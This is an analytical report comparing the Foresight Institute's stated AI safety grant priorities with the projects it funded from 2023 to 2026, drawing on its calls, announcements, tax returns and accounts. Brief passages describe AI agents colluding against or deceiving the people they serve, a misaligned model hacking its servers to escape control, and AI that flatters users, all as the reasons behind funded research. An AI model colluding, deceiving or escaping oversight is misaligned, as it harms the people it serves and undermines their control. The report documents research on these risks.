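# Foresight Institute's AI safety grants: stated priorities and funded projects, 2023 to 2026

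## The grants programme and the records it leaves

The Foresight Institute, a nonprofit research organisation in San Francisco, has made grants for AI safety since August 2023. AI safety is the work of keeping advanced AI systems from doing serious harm, and Foresight concentrates on existential risks, which threaten humanity's survival or its whole future. It publishes calls for proposals describing the projects it would like to support, and later names people and organisations that received money. The funded projects may not match the stated priorities, because Foresight can only choose among the applications it receives and its donors may have priorities of their own.

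Christine Peterson and Eric Drexler, an early theorist of nanotechnology (engineering at the scale of molecules), founded the Foresight Institute in 1986, according to its *About* page. It has since expanded into longevity, neurotechnology, space and computing. Its revenue stayed below $1 million a year from 2010 to 2020 but reached $9.4 million in 2024, according to *The Foresight Institute*, a page in ProPublica's database of nonprofit tax returns. Allison Duettmann, the chief executive, started the AI safety grants. She wrote her master's thesis in that field and has hosted yearly AI strategy workshops since 2017. From 2020 the workshops turned towards security and cryptography, where the institute claims a "historically strong community" in a funding appeal on Manifund, a site where donors fund charitable projects. The institute launched the grants together with a yearly $10,000 prize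 for usable computer security, which two software companies, Agoric and Protocol Labs, sponsored, according to its recording *Foresight AI Safety Grant & Computer Security Prize Launch*. With those connections, Foresight could expect good security applications from the start.

### The three original areas

When the Foresight Institute announced the programme, with a budget of $1 million to $1.2 million a year, it named three focus areas that it considered "potentially under-explored". It added automated research and forecasting in November 2024. Many other funders support alignment research, which aims to give AI systems goals that fit what people want. Foresight later listed general alignment research among the things it does not fund.

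The case for neurotechnology starts from the worry that engineers may build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can match people at most intellectual work, before anyone knows how to give it acceptable goals. A whole brain emulation (WBE) would be a software copy of a human mind, made by modelling a particular brain in enough detail to reproduce its behaviour. In its Manifund appeal, Foresight argues that a WBE might be aligned "simply by being based directly on human brains", and that its presence could lower the risk from an unaligned AGI. The appeal does not explain how, but presumably emulations could do work that people would otherwise hand to an AGI, or help to supervise one.

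Emulations help only if they arrive in time, and mapping a whole brain is slow and expensive. Foresight therefore also asks for lo-fi emulations, which are cheaper approximations of a mind trained on recordings of behaviour and brain activity, and for brain-computer interfaces (BCIs), devices that read from or write to the nervous system. One of its example projects would film an animal throughout its life, then train a model to behave as the animal does, without using any brain data. The weakest step in the argument is probably the assumption that copying a mind produces an aligned one. People differ widely in what they want and how they treat others, and a rough copy might lose the traits that made the original trustworthy.

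Security and cryptography bear more directly on AI safety. An AI system runs on computers that thieves, spies or saboteurs can break into, so better computer security is useful whatever one believes about the system's goals. Cryptography, the mathematics of keeping and proving secrets, could also help rivals trust an agreement. If two companies agreed to limit some kind of AI development, neither would want to open its systems to the other's inspectors. Privacy-preserving verification could let each prove that it was keeping to the limit without revealing anything else. The Foresight Institute reported on social media that the physicist Anthony Aguirre proposed something similar for AI hardware at one of its workshops in 2024. Under his proposal, nations would agree on rules for computing power, and security measures in hardware and software would enforce them.

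One security grant went to Harriet Farlow. Cybersecurity specialists often define risk as severity multiplied by likelihood. According to Foresight, research on AI security had dealt mostly with severity. Farlow set out to estimate how likely an attacker is to exploit a given weakness.

The remaining area concerns multipolar scenarios, futures with many powerful AI systems and human groups, none of them dominant. The risks there include AI agents colluding against the people they serve or deceiving one another, rather than a single system escaping control. An agent acting for someone may also pursue its own goals, which economists call a principal-agent problem. Game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, can identify when agents benefit from collusion. Researchers can then put agents into a simulated world, watch what they do, and change the rules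 until the agents benefit more from honest cooperation. Joel Pyykkö and Roland Pihlakas's Aintelope project clearly fits this area, since they built benchmarks, or standard tests, for groups of AI agents. All work of this kind leaves open whether agents in a small simulated world behave like the ones that companies will deploy.

Foresight treated all of these arguments as open to question. In the Manifund appeal, it invited projects "exploring why this area may not be impactful". It also said that one of the most likely ways the programme could fail was that the chosen areas would turn out not to matter for AI safety, in which case even successful projects would achieve little.

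### How Foresight chooses

Foresight Institute's *AI Safety Grant Program* (2025) describes a two-stage review. Staff first check whether a proposal falls within the focus areas. Technical advisers then review those that pass, and Foresight may invite the applicant to a 15-minute interview. The January 2025 call, Foresight Institute's *Request for Proposals* (2025), set slightly stricter rules, with at least three advisers for each proposal and an interview for everyone who reached the second stage. The current call, Foresight Institute's *AI for Science & Safety Nodes*, last updated in September 2026, keeps the two stages.

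Five criteria decide the outcome under the 2025 guidelines:

- how far the project could reduce existential risk from AI;
- whether it can make real progress before AGI arrives, with concrete results preferably within one to three years;
- how well it fits the focus areas;
- whether the team can carry it out;
- whether it is a gamble with a large possible payoff.

Some of these criteria conflict. An ambitious brain emulation project scores well as a high-risk bet but badly on speed, and Foresight has not published how it weights the criteria. The 2026 call keeps all five and adds a preference for projects that use AI as their main tool.

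The procedure also limits what comparing grants with calls can show. Staff turn away proposals outside the focus areas before an adviser reads them, and in the early calls each area's list of wanted work included "other concrete approaches in this area". Almost any grant will therefore match some area, so matching an area is weak evidence that Foresight followed its priorities. The division of grants among the areas is more informative, as is which of the specific items in a call, such as lo-fi emulation or privacy-preserving verification, received any funding.

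### What each kind of record can show

The calls are good evidence of Foresight's intent. They set out subjects, terms and a yearly budget, but not how much of the budget each area should get. In January 2025 Foresight wrote only that it would split the money "across our different focus areas". Without a planned share for neurotechnology or security, a reader can tell that an area got less than the others, but not that it got less than Foresight intended.

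The most detailed source on individual grants is the recipient announcement, a newsletter item or post about newly funded projects. In March 2025, for instance, Foresight Institute's *New AI Grantees, XHope Course, AI x Bio Workshop* introduced six projects, each with a title, the people responsible and a sentence or two on the work. That is usually enough to place a project in an area, but the announcement gives no amounts. Foresight's grants have ranged from $10,000 to over $300,000, so the area with the most projects may not have received the most money.

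Foresight also keeps a grantee list on its website, which gives even less detail. In November 2025, the list on its *Secure AI Grant* page had 17 entries, with names and affiliations but no project titles, areas, dates or sums. The affiliations can also mislead. The March 2025 newsletter placed PK Douglas, who was to build a computing model inspired by the brain's circuits, at University College London and the Institute for Advanced Consciousness Studies, but the list places Douglas at Neurotrust AI. To find out what a grantee did with the money, readers have to go back to the announcements.

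The Cooperative AI Foundation (2025), a charity that supports research on cooperation among AI systems and people, publishes more than this about its grants. Its list of recent grants, updated in July 2025, gives the recipient, sum, years and a summary for each one. For example, Eugene Vinitsky at New York University received $150,974 to study how AI agents adapt to new partners, and Finale Doshi-Velez at Harvard received $213,707 for work on humanitarian negotiations. Readers can add up the money by subject, after converting some sums from pounds and Swedish kronor. The foundation noted that four grants from 2025 were still missing from the page.

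Foresight is not unusually secretive for a funder. *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*, from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI companies, lists 11 new grantees' projects by organisation and title under a total of more than $5 million.

Some grants may appear in no public list. Under its media policy, Foresight asks recipients to approve what it publishes about them and lets them opt out of the website, the newsletter or social media. It also promises to respect the confidentiality of sensitive projects. A missing name is therefore poor evidence that Foresight made no grant. Security researchers who study unrepaired weaknesses also have more reason than neuroscientists to stay out of public lists, and if they do, the public record understates how much security work Foresight funds. Foresight has not disclosed how many grants are missing, but the managers of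 the Long-Term Future Fund, which also supports AI safety, reported in *April 2023* (Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) that 52 of their 327 grantees had asked to stay out of the public reports. Those grants came to $1.41 million of the roughly $12 million paid.

The accounts and tax filings record the money by accounting category. In its audited statements for 2024, the Foresight Institute (2026) reported $1,521,588 for its "AI Safety Program" as a single line. This agrees with the $1.5 million in AI safety grants reported to supporters in Foresight Institute's *November 2024 Newsletter* (2024), so the total looks sound. How the money was divided among the focus areas remains unknown.

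The tax filing adds some names. Most tax-exempt organisations in the United States must file a yearly return, Form 990, with the tax authority. Foresight's return for 2024, which the data site Siviq reproduces in Siviq's *The Foresight Institute*, covers $1,468,345 in grants:

| Recipients in 2024 | Amount | Detail in the return |
|---|---|---|
| US organisations | $778,845 | 11 names, each with a sum |
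| Foreign recipients | $596,000 | Total only |
| US individuals | $93,500 | Total only |

Foresight's 2024 tax return doesn't name the recipients of 47 percent of the grant money. For the named recipients, it lists the purpose only as "Research grant" or "General purpose", so readers can't tell neurotechnology grants from cryptography grants. The return also covers the whole institute, not just the AI safety programme. It includes $10,000 for the Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints, which does not appear to be an AI safety grant. Foresight did not sign the return until November 2025, and ProPublica has none for a later year.

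Foresight's accounts show that at the end of 2024 it held $1,424,369 that donors had reserved for AI safety, and a separate $2,027,648 for an endowment for whole brain emulation. In its Manifund appeal, it had offered to accept money for just one of its three areas if a funder preferred that. If one area receives more than the others, this may therefore reflect donors' preferences more than Foresight's own judgement.

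### Sorting projects into areas

The Foresight Institute lets projects belong to several areas. It told applicants to tick "all applicable categories" on its late 2024 application form, and it encouraged proposals that combined areas in its January 2025 call. The announcements do not show which categories applicants ticked, and counting a project under every area it touches would make the areas look larger than they are.

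The comparison therefore counts each project once, under the area its described work mainly serves, regardless of the recipient's field. For example, a cryptographer's project simulating bargaining among AI agents counts under multipolar scenarios. The areas are those open when Foresight made the grant, and doubtful cases are marked. This rule hides the breadth of projects that span two areas, and a description of one or two sentences sometimes gives little basis for choosing between them.

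In 2024 Foresight announced a grant to Jamie Joyce for "Mapping Approaches to AI Safety via Autonomous Research Agents" and automated "deliberation mapping". The agents are AI programs that search for and sort information with little supervision. A deliberation map sets out the claims for and against a position and how they connect. Joyce planned to use both to survey the overlap between AI safety and neurotechnology. The project could be classed as neurotechnology for its subject or as automated research for its method.

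At the time, Foresight had not yet opened an area for automated research, but its neurotechnology call explicitly welcomed "general scoping/mapping" of the field. Joyce's agents were a means of producing such a survey, so the project is classified under neurotechnology. That classification is marked as uncertain because building the agents may well have taken most of the work. If Joyce had applied a year later, the proposal could have gone under automated research.

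## The first three areas and their recipients, August 2023 to October 2024

When the Foresight Institute opened the programme in August 2023, one recurring donation of about $1 million a year covered most of the budget. Foresight sought more donors in its launch newsletter, *Exciting announcement launching our grant for underexplored approaches to AI safety*.

Foresight accepted applications on a rolling basis and aimed to reply within eight weeks. Applicants had to name the focus area they were applying to and provide a short summary, a budget, some background on themselves and at least two references. Foresight invited sceptics to apply from the start, so someone who thought brain emulation would arrive too late to matter could have applied for a grant to make that case.

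### More good applications than money

The Foresight Institute reported its first results in the Manifund appeal. It had funded 10 projects for $440,000, an average of $44,000 each, and had turned down 12 other applications it thought worthy of support because it had run out of money. Those 12 had requested between $890,000 and $3.1 million in total. The range is probably wide because applicants gave both a minimum and a larger sum they could use. The appeal is undated, but $440,000 is a little over five months of funding at $1 million a year, so Foresight may have written it around the start of 2024.

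Many of the winners received only the lower end of what they had requested. Foresight estimated that the 10 funded projects could have used $2.4 million well, but they received $440,000, or 18 percent of that. The same amount would have fully funded about two of them. Spreading the money makes sense if nobody can predict which projects will work, but a team with a fifth of its ideal budget is more likely to stall.

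Foresight was aware of that danger. It named two likely ways for the programme to fail. Its chosen areas might turn out not to matter, or most projects might prove weaker than expected or hit obstacles and miss their milestones. Foresight asked Manifund's donors for $1 million, which would have doubled what it could give away. It planned to spend 80 percent of any donations on grants and the other 20 percent on administration, including advisers' fees and checks on grantees.

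### Security: incidents, training and "boundaries"

By mid-2024 the Foresight Institute had publicised seven funded projects on social media, including Jamie Joyce's survey of AI safety and neurotechnology. Foresight classifies three of the others as security projects.

Harriet Farlow's study of the likelihood of attacks on AI systems is the best documented of these projects. Farlow runs Mileva Security Labs, an AI security company, and received $50,000 from Foresight, according to MINT's *AI Security Likelihood Analysis*. MINT, the philosopher Seth Lazar's research group, advised the project. Farlow and the researcher Tania Sadhani planned to build an open database of AI incidents and use it to estimate how often attackers exploit particular weaknesses. The attacks include tricking a car into missing a stop sign and extracting private data from a model.

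Farlow and Sadhani presented an interim report and part of the database in *The AI Security Likelihood Project*, an episode of their podcast. Six months later, they discussed the final report in *How Likely Are AI Security Incidents?*. Black Hat MEA's *Harriet Farlow* records that Farlow also presented the research at a security conference, under a title describing cyber security as "a subset of AI security", though most people in the field would describe AI security as a subset of cyber security.

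A database of this kind includes only incidents that somebody noticed and made public. Companies have good reasons to keep quiet about break-ins, so estimates based on the database will probably be too low, and they can't account for attacks that nobody has tried yet. The project still fits the security area well, but its link to existential risk is weaker because the attacks it covers mostly threaten businesses and their customers.

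That weakness is greater in Abhinav Singh's SecureOps, a training course for companies that use large language models, the systems behind chatbots. Participants learn by attacking a practice application, in exercises modelled on "capture the flag" contests, where players break into a system to find hidden text. The course starts with the basics of language model security and goes on to building AI agents that do security work. The subject is plainly computer security, but Foresight's call asked for security techniques that might scale up to more advanced AI, and Singh was teaching companies to use existing products safely. The grant makes most sense if one thinks the shortage of trained people is the main obstacle to AI security.

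Chris Lakin's workshop fits only loosely. It brought researchers together to formalise "boundaries" in complex systems. A cell's membrane is one example, and another is a person's body and private life, which others should not enter without permission. If researchers could define boundaries mathematically, they might be able to define safe AI behaviour as behaviour that leaves other beings' boundaries intact. Foresight called the workshop "a major step" towards a new research subfield, but as its funder, Foresight may not be a neutral judge.

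Foresight Institute's *Security technologies for securing AI systems* lists the workshop among its past projects, but the workshop has little to do with protecting computers. It would fit at least as well under multipolar scenarios, since respecting boundaries concerns how agents treat each other. This report follows Foresight in counting it as security, though the classification is doubtful.

None of these projects involved cryptography, which the call had listed with computer security from the start. Foresight's list of past projects includes some that did, but the list has no dates, so it is unclear whether those grants belong to the first period. One team planned to work out which attackers a cryptographic defence for AI must withstand, and expected to break several existing schemes. Foresight also supported OpenMined, a nonprofit that builds privacy software, in its work with the British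 government's AI safety institute.

### Multipolar scenarios: benchmarks, a game and a sandbox

Joel Pyykkö and Roland Pihlakas drew on biology for their Aintelope project, a clear fit for the multipolar area. An animal has to balance food against water, rest and safety, and too much of one can be as bad as too little. Pyykkö and Pihlakas wanted benchmarks that test whether AI agents can balance several goals in this way while sharing a world with other agents. AI safety researchers commonly worry about agents that pursue one goal without limit, so the tests are relevant even when only one agent is present.

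Pyykkö and Pihlakas also experimented with a biologically inspired form of reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards. The Foresight Institute reported "significant improvements over existing industry standards in seven benchmarks". This is hard to interpret without knowing how large the improvements were or which methods were used for comparison. If the two wrote the seven benchmarks themselves, the result is less impressive, because they would have known how agents would be scored. The benchmarks are probably their more lasting contribution, because other teams can run them on their own agents.

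Foresight Institute's *Safe multi-agent scenarios* lists this project's description twice among its past projects, apparently once for each man, so a count of Foresight's multipolar grants could include it twice.

Jonas Emanuel Müller received a grant for software that helps run Intelligence Rising, a role-playing game about the development of advanced AI. Researchers from Cambridge, Oxford and Wichita State universities designed the game, and its organisers run it as a workshop for people in government, industry and universities. Modeling Cooperation, a research project on competition in AI, had built a web application that takes over part of the facilitators' work. Müller asked for money to maintain and improve the application as demand for the workshops grew.

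Intelligence Rising is a reasonable but indirect fit for this area. Foresight asked for "multi-agent game simulations", and in this one people play the agents. Officials can use it to see how a race between AI developers might unfold, which is close to the area's purpose. But it won't produce much evidence about how AI agents behave, and the grant paid for more workshops, not new research.

Keenan Pepper's Embedded Agency Playgrounds fits more loosely. Most theories of intelligent agents treat the agent as separate from the world it acts on. An embedded agent is part of its world, so its actions can change its own workings. Pepper argued that a superintelligent AI would end up embedded whether or not people wanted it to, since understanding its place in the world and gaining access to its own workings would help it with almost any task. It would be very risky if this first happened suddenly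 on the internet, so Pepper proposed to study it in small, mathematically simple sandboxes, hoping to see the predicted effects long before they became a concern in capable models.

This is a sensible safety project. Foresight listed it among its multi-agent projects, but the danger it addresses arises with a single agent, and nothing in Foresight's description involves collusion, bargaining or multiple agents. A preliminary report was still to come in mid-2024.

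### Little neurotechnology and no sceptics

Of the seven publicised projects, three were about security, three about multipolar scenarios and one about neurotechnology. Lakin's workshop and Pepper's sandboxes fit their areas most loosely, and excluding them leaves two projects on security, two on multipolar scenarios and one on neurotechnology. The neurotechnology project is Joyce's, and it may not belong in that area. Although Foresight had named neurotechnology first among its areas, none of the seven projects involved emulating a brain, training a lo-fi emulation or building a brain-computer interface (BCI).

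Seven projects are a small sample, and Foresight chose which ones to publicise. It had made at least ten grants by the time of the Manifund appeal, so the posts leave some out, and any of those could have gone to neuroscientists. Still, the seven projects suggest that Foresight found fundable security and multipolar projects more easily than neuroscience ones, perhaps because a workshop or a training course can do something useful with $44,000, while brain research needs laboratories, animals and expensive microscopes.

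None of the seven took up Foresight's invitation to argue that an area was a poor focus, and neither did any project in its lists of past security and multi-agent work. Joyce came closest, because a map of the debate about neurotechnology and AI safety has to include the case against. Foresight may have received no such proposals. A researcher who doubts that an area matters has little reason to spend months on it, and even less to ask for money from a funder that has just chosen to fund it. Foresight would probably have had to commission such criticism to get it.

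In November 2025 the Foresight Institute's grantee list still included Farlow, Pyykkö and Müller, but not Singh, Lakin or Pepper. The list therefore omits the two projects with the weakest connection to their areas, which makes the early grants seem to fit their areas more closely than they did. The omissions may not have been deliberate on Foresight's part, since grantees can ask to be left off its website.

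### The 2024 money

Published figures for Foresight's grants in 2024 differ by a factor of almost two. The Foresight Institute (2024) told supporters that its grants totalled $1.5 million, while Grantable, a site that helps organisations find funders, counts 11 grants worth $779,000.

The lower figure, from Grantable, is incomplete. On the American tax return, organisations report grants in separate schedules by type of recipient, and Grantable's figure matches the amount given to organisations in the United States. It leaves out grants to foreign recipients and individuals, which bring the total to $1,468,345. Grantable also shows no grants for 2023, when Foresight gave $856,909, according to Siviq.

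A smaller gap remains between the tax return and the audited accounts. In Foresight Institute's *Statement of Financial Position*, the "AI Safety Program" cost $1,521,588, which is $53,243 more than all the grants in the return. Foresight classed $39,282 of this cost as management, which is presumably not grant money. The other $13,961 perhaps went to transfer fees or advisers.

This explanation is a guess, and the close match may be partly coincidence. The return also includes the church grant, so the true gap is probably larger. Foresight's accounts also list $32,520 separately for awards, some of which may appear in the return as grants to individuals. Timing is probably not the cause, because Foresight used the accrual method in both documents, recording costs when it incurred them rather than when it paid them.

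By either measure, Foresight spent well above the $1 million to $1.2 million a year it had announced at the launch. In November 2024, *New funding category open in Foresight's AI safety grants* announced a larger budget and a fourth area. Part of the increase brought the budget up to what Foresight was already spending.

Foresight's return names the American organisations, and some of them match names on its later grantee list:

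| US recipient in 2024 | Amount | Matching entry on the November 2025 list |
|---|---|---|
| Empiriqal | $145,419 | None |
| FAR AI | $107,110 | None |
| University of Pennsylvania | $100,000 | None |
| Midfield Security | $90,000 | None |
| Convergence Analysis | $77,116 | Jonas Emanuel Müller |
| MATS Research | $70,000 | MATS Research; Kola Ayonrinde |
| Ashgro | $59,200 | None |
| Institute for Advanced Consciousness Studies | $50,000 | Leonardo Christov-Moore |
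| Neurotrust | $50,000 | PK Douglas |
| Open Collective Foundation | $20,000 | None |
| Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints | $10,000 | None |

The four matching organisations received $247,116, or 17 percent of the grant money in the return. Even these matches are based only on affiliation. The $77,116 for Convergence Analysis may have been Müller's grant for Intelligence Rising, but nothing in the return confirms it. Farlow's $50,000 is probably included in the foreign total, since her partners were Australian universities.

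Among the other recipients, Ashgro and the Open Collective Foundation acted as fiscal sponsors, charities that hold money for projects that aren't legal entities, so their names don't identify who did the work.

If Neurotrust's $50,000 paid for Douglas's brain-inspired computing project, which Foresight announced in March 2025, Foresight booked the grant at least two months before announcing it. A count based on announcements would then put the grant in the wrong year.

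The nine grants left after excluding the two marked "General purpose" averaged about $83,000, nearly twice the first-round average. Organisations tend to ask for more than individuals do, which may explain much of the difference. Foresight also had more money to give by then.

### A reserve for brain emulation

At the end of 2024, Foresight had $1,424,369 that donors had reserved for AI safety, enough for almost a year of grants at the 2024 rate. A year earlier, its reserved funds for all purposes totaled $412,722, so the shortage described in the Manifund appeal had eased considerably.

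The $2,027,648 for whole brain emulation is an endowment, money invested to support something over many years. Foresight classed all of its endowment money in its tax return as a term endowment, which it may spend after a certain date or event. It was aiming for $20 million to support "parallel research efforts" on emulation, so it had raised about a tenth of its target. One of its talks that November was titled "WBE Fast Grants and Grand Prize Endowment", which suggests it planned both small grants and a large prize.

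The exact size of the endowment is unclear. Foresight reported $2,415,102 in its return, which is $387,454 more than in its audited accounts, and doesn't explain the difference in either document.

Much of the new money arrived as cryptocurrency. The Foresight Institute received $4,491,357 in cryptocurrency in 2024, restricted to AI safety and the endowment. Its tax return lists one non-cash contribution of $4,486,088, so nearly all of it seems to have been a single gift. If so, one donor's interest in emulation may have done more than the calls to direct money towards neurotechnology.

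Foresight's usual policy is to convert most cryptocurrency gifts into dollars quickly, but at the end of the year it still held $3,035,112 in cryptocurrencies, about four-fifths of it in bitcoin. The accounts record these holdings at cost and do not show which of them belonged to the endowment. The endowment's actual value may therefore have risen or fallen with the price of bitcoin.

The endowment was larger than Foresight's total spending on AI safety in 2024. Foresight had publicised fewer projects in neurotechnology than in either of the other two areas, but it held the most money in reserve for neurotechnology. That money had not yet funded any research.

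## A fourth area and a larger budget, November 2024 to September 2025

The Foresight Institute (2024) opened its fourth focus area, automated research and forecasting, in November 2024. It wanted projects that use AI to speed up research towards safe AGI, and projects that make good forecasts on the subject cheaper to produce. In a later call, it said it wanted AI to do the forecasting because people don't have time to keep forecasts current for every technology and for the ways technologies affect each other, while AI systems could work on them around the clock.

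In November the Foresight Institute also set a budget of $1.5 million to $2 million a year, roughly what it was already spending, and replaced rolling applications with four deadlines a year. It now described neurotechnology as a way "to integrate with or compete against AGI". People would integrate through brain-computer interfaces that improve their thinking or help them work with an AGI, and compete through emulations, which Foresight hoped would be easier to understand and align than an AGI.

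The original case for the area rested mainly on emulation. An interface could be useful long before anyone completes an emulation, but a faster link between a person and an AI also gives the AI a more direct way to influence that person. The link therefore improves safety only if the AI is already fairly trustworthy or the person can control what passes through.

### More money and narrower calls

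In January 2025 the Foresight Institute raised the budget to between $4.5 million and $5.5 million a year, almost three times the range it had given two months earlier. It cited "shortening AGI timelines" as the reason for the programme but did not explain where the extra money would come from. At the end of 2024, donors had reserved only about $1.4 million for AI safety, so most of the new budget must have depended on later gifts or on Foresight's general funds.

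Foresight then became more particular about what it would fund. In its mid-2025 guidelines, the Foresight Institute held general proposals to "a far higher standard" and advised people not to send them. Foresight Institute's *New 5M RFPs Tickets for Vision Weekend Grants Deadline*, a newsletter from about the start of June, announced that the programme would request specific work in 39 areas. These are presumably the individual items in the four detailed calls that Foresight published, one for each focus area:

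| Focus area | Work requested in mid-2025 |
|---|---|
| Security | AI tools that find software weaknesses and test defences by attacking them; systems with mathematical proofs of their security; privacy-enhancing cryptography; decentralised computing for AI |
| Automated research and forecasting | Open-source AI research assistants; AI systems that produce, compare and update forecasts |
| Multi-agent scenarios | Ways to prevent collusion and manipulation when AI agents make agreements; agents that negotiate and enforce mutually beneficial deals; AI that helps groups coordinate |
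| Neurotechnology | Lo-fi emulations; AI models trained on brain data; secure BCIs; AI designs and analysis tools that borrow from neuroscience |

The biggest change was in neurotechnology. The January call listed whole brain emulation separately, but Foresight Institute's *Neurotechnology for Safe AI Grant* does not include it in the specific work requested. Foresight now preferred "pragmatic, functional approaches", such as lo-fi emulation, to "costly long-term research". It still wanted datasets linking brain maps to simulations and AI safety, which left some room for work related to whole brain emulation.

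The Foresight Institute also asked for "brain-aligned" AI models. Researchers would record people's brain activity, then adjust an AI model until its internal activity resembled the recordings. Foresight hoped these models would reason more like people and behave better towards them. It argued that the human brain is the only working example of a general intelligence aligned with human values.

The automation call carried a risk that the other three areas mostly avoid, because a tool that reads papers, proposes hypotheses and runs experiments can speed up the development of dangerous AI as easily as safety research. The Foresight Institute therefore favoured projects with a plan to prevent misuse. It also favoured open-source tools, to stop a few companies from controlling them, but misuse of these tools is hard to prevent because anyone can use them.

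### Six projects in March 2025

In March 2025, the Foresight Institute announced six projects, three in neurotechnology and three in automated research and forecasting. It probably chose them from applications it received by December 31, 2024, the first deadline after the fourth area opened.

Uwe Kortshagen of the University of Minnesota and Ed Boyden of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) planned to make the living brain more transparent. Brain tissue scatters light, which blurs a microscope's view of anything far below the surface. The chemicals researchers use to clear dead tissue would kill a living animal, so Kortshagen and Boyden proposed using silicon nanoparticles that living tissue can tolerate. According to the Foresight Institute, these would "drastically reduce" scattering, allowing scientists to image deeper in the brain at higher resolution and build better neural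 interfaces.

Richie Kohman, of the brain emulation company Eon Systems, set out to write a "master protocol" for preparing whole, preserved mammalian brains so that researchers could map the connections between neurons with light microscopes. Researchers have traditionally done this mapping, called connectomics, with electron microscopes, which are slow and expensive. The Foresight Institute described the protocol as a route to mapping and reverse engineering the human brain, and from there to "human-aligned neuroAI".

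PK Douglas's project was a computing model based on canonical microcircuits, small patterns of wiring that recur across the brain's outer layer. Douglas wanted the model to connect the neuroscientist David Marr's three levels of explanation: what a brain computes, the procedure it follows and the physical parts that carry it out. The project needed no new brain map. It fits the later request for AI designs borrowed from neuroscience better than it fits anything named in the January call, where it would have come under "other approaches".

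Benjamin Wilson of the forecasting platform Metaculus planned an open-source forecasting bot with AI research tools. People could use the tools to support their own reasoning, and developers could build on the code. Paul Schneider of PRIORB wanted to test whether AI agents forecast better after discussing a question with each other. Discussion can help human experts because they know different things and make different mistakes. Copies of one AI model would mostly make the same mistakes, which is probably why Schneider wanted a diverse group of agents.

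The grant for Lovkush Agarwal's project, AI Safety Scientist, paid for computing power at AI Safety Camp, which brings people together to work on safety projects. Participants would try to automate parts of safety research, such as generating ideas and writing code. They would also study how researchers already use AI tools and what gets in their way. Of the three automation and forecasting projects, this one has the most direct link to AI safety, because a better forecast reduces risk only if someone with power acts on it.

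None of the six projects was mainly about security or multi-agent safety, although the Foresight Institute listed those two funding areas first in the same newsletter. The order may mean little, since automation had come first in November and multipolar scenarios last. Schneider's project involves several agents, but its purpose is accurate prediction, so it counts under forecasting.

### Five more in July

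The March announcement by itself would suggest that Foresight had lost interest in security and multi-agent work. Two June newsletters, the early June issue and *New Tech Tree for Secure AI Nobel Laureate David Baker Interview*, don't correct that impression, because neither named new recipients of AI safety grants. Foresight did report a $10,000 award for an AI model of how cells specialise, but that came out of a longevity workshop.

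In late July, however, Foresight Institute's *New AI Grantees Important Deadlines AI x Bio Talks* introduced five projects, only one of them in neurotechnology. Dawn Song, at the University of California, received a grant for a large benchmark that tests whether leading AI systems can find and exploit weaknesses in real software. Foresight had funded similar work before, and lists an undated project that tested language models on "capture the flag" hacking exercises, partly because a misaligned model might hack its own servers to escape human control.

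Two of the July projects clearly involved several agents. Richard Mallah, of the Center for AI Risk Management & Alignment, planned a platform that runs AI agents, detects when their actions affect each other and settles their disagreements automatically. The people who deploy the agents would need to trust the platform, but not one another. Mallah planned to use mechanism design, the study of how to write rules that lead self-interested parties to good outcomes. The project closely matches the multi-agent call. However, the platform would be a single point of failure, since anyone who corrupted it could bias every settlement.

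Adam Binksmith's AI Village puts leading AI agents in a shared online environment where they pursue loosely defined goals over long periods while the public watches and chats with them. The Foresight Institute wanted the project to make AI's abilities and limits "legible and emotionally salient" to a broad audience. The project might also reproduce known problems such as deception, and outside researchers might later use its infrastructure. It is mostly public education, but counts as multi-agent work because the agents share an environment.

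Zhonghao He and Tianyi Qiu's project is the hardest to assign to one of Foresight's areas. It addresses value lock-in, the danger that AI fixes society's present moral views and stops further moral progress. He and Qiu had already collected evidence of the effect and designed a change to language models' algorithms to reduce both lock-in and the models' tendency to flatter users. They would use the grant to build and test the change. The work looks much like general alignment research, which Foresight says it doesn't fund. The nearest area is multi-agent scenarios, which covers how groups of people form shared preferences with AI's help, so the project counts there as a doubtful case.

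The remaining grant went to Philip Shiu, also at Eon Systems, who planned to grow "microislands" of about 25 mammalian neurons, record their activity, then map their connections and the positions of their proteins. If the map allows researchers to predict the recorded activity, they could eventually infer how a brain works from its structure alone. Brain emulation needs this inference because a wiring diagram doesn't show how strongly each neuron responds to the others.

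| Focus area | March 2025 | July 2025 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurotechnology | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Automated research and forecasting | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Multi-agent scenarios | 0 | 3 | 3 (1 doubtful) |
| Security | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The two batches are almost opposites, so neither reliably shows what Foresight favoured. When they are combined, neurotechnology ranks first and security last, the reverse of what Foresight publicised in its first year. Security researchers may prefer to stay out of announcements, and Foresight also supported security in other ways. In June 2025 it launched a "tech tree" for secure AI, an online map of technical approaches, open problems and the people working on them.

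Foresight also appears to have funded more neurotechnology than it first publicised, judging by its own lists of past projects. In 2025 these lists showed ten affiliations for neurotechnology, seven for multi-agent work and four for security. Affiliations are only a rough guide to the number of projects, because Kortshagen and Boyden's single project probably accounts for two of the ten, and the security page describes more projects than it gives affiliations. One of the ten is the University of Pennsylvania, so the university's $100,000 grant from 2024 may well have been for neurotechnology.

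The Foresight Institute seems to list Jamie Joyce's survey of AI safety and neurotechnology, which was hard to classify in the first period, under two areas. Its past neurotechnology projects include a debate-mapping platform, and its past automation projects include AI assistants that explore where AI safety meets neurotechnology and security. The two entries may not both refer to Joyce's work.

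Eleven projects also look too few for the stated budget. If they came from two of the year's four rounds, their half of the budget would be at least $2.25 million, or more than $200,000 per project. Foresight's grants to American organisations in 2024 averaged about $83,000. Either the grants had become much larger, or Foresight made others that it did not announce, or it spent less than it planned.

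### The timeline objection to the neurotechnology grants

The neurotechnology grants are harder to defend than the others under Foresight's own criteria. Foresight wanted concrete results within one to three years and "significant advancements in AI safety within short timelines". A forecasting bot easily meets the first criterion, since a small team can write one and score its predictions within months.

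Brain mapping looks too slow by comparison, and too remote from AI safety. Before Kohman's protocol could lead to an emulation, researchers would have to use it to map a whole mammalian brain, probably a mouse's. They would then have to learn to predict neurons' behaviour from the map, repeat the work for a human brain, run the result on a computer and show that the copy was trustworthy, all before AGI arrived. Shiu's project addresses the prediction problem with 25 neurons, while a human brain has about 86 billion. The Foresight Institute called the project "an initial step" that "may ultimately support" emulation.

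Better microscopy and tissue processing would help neuroscientists of every kind, so ordinary science funders have good reason to pay for them. This weakens the argument that a small AI safety programme needs to fund them.

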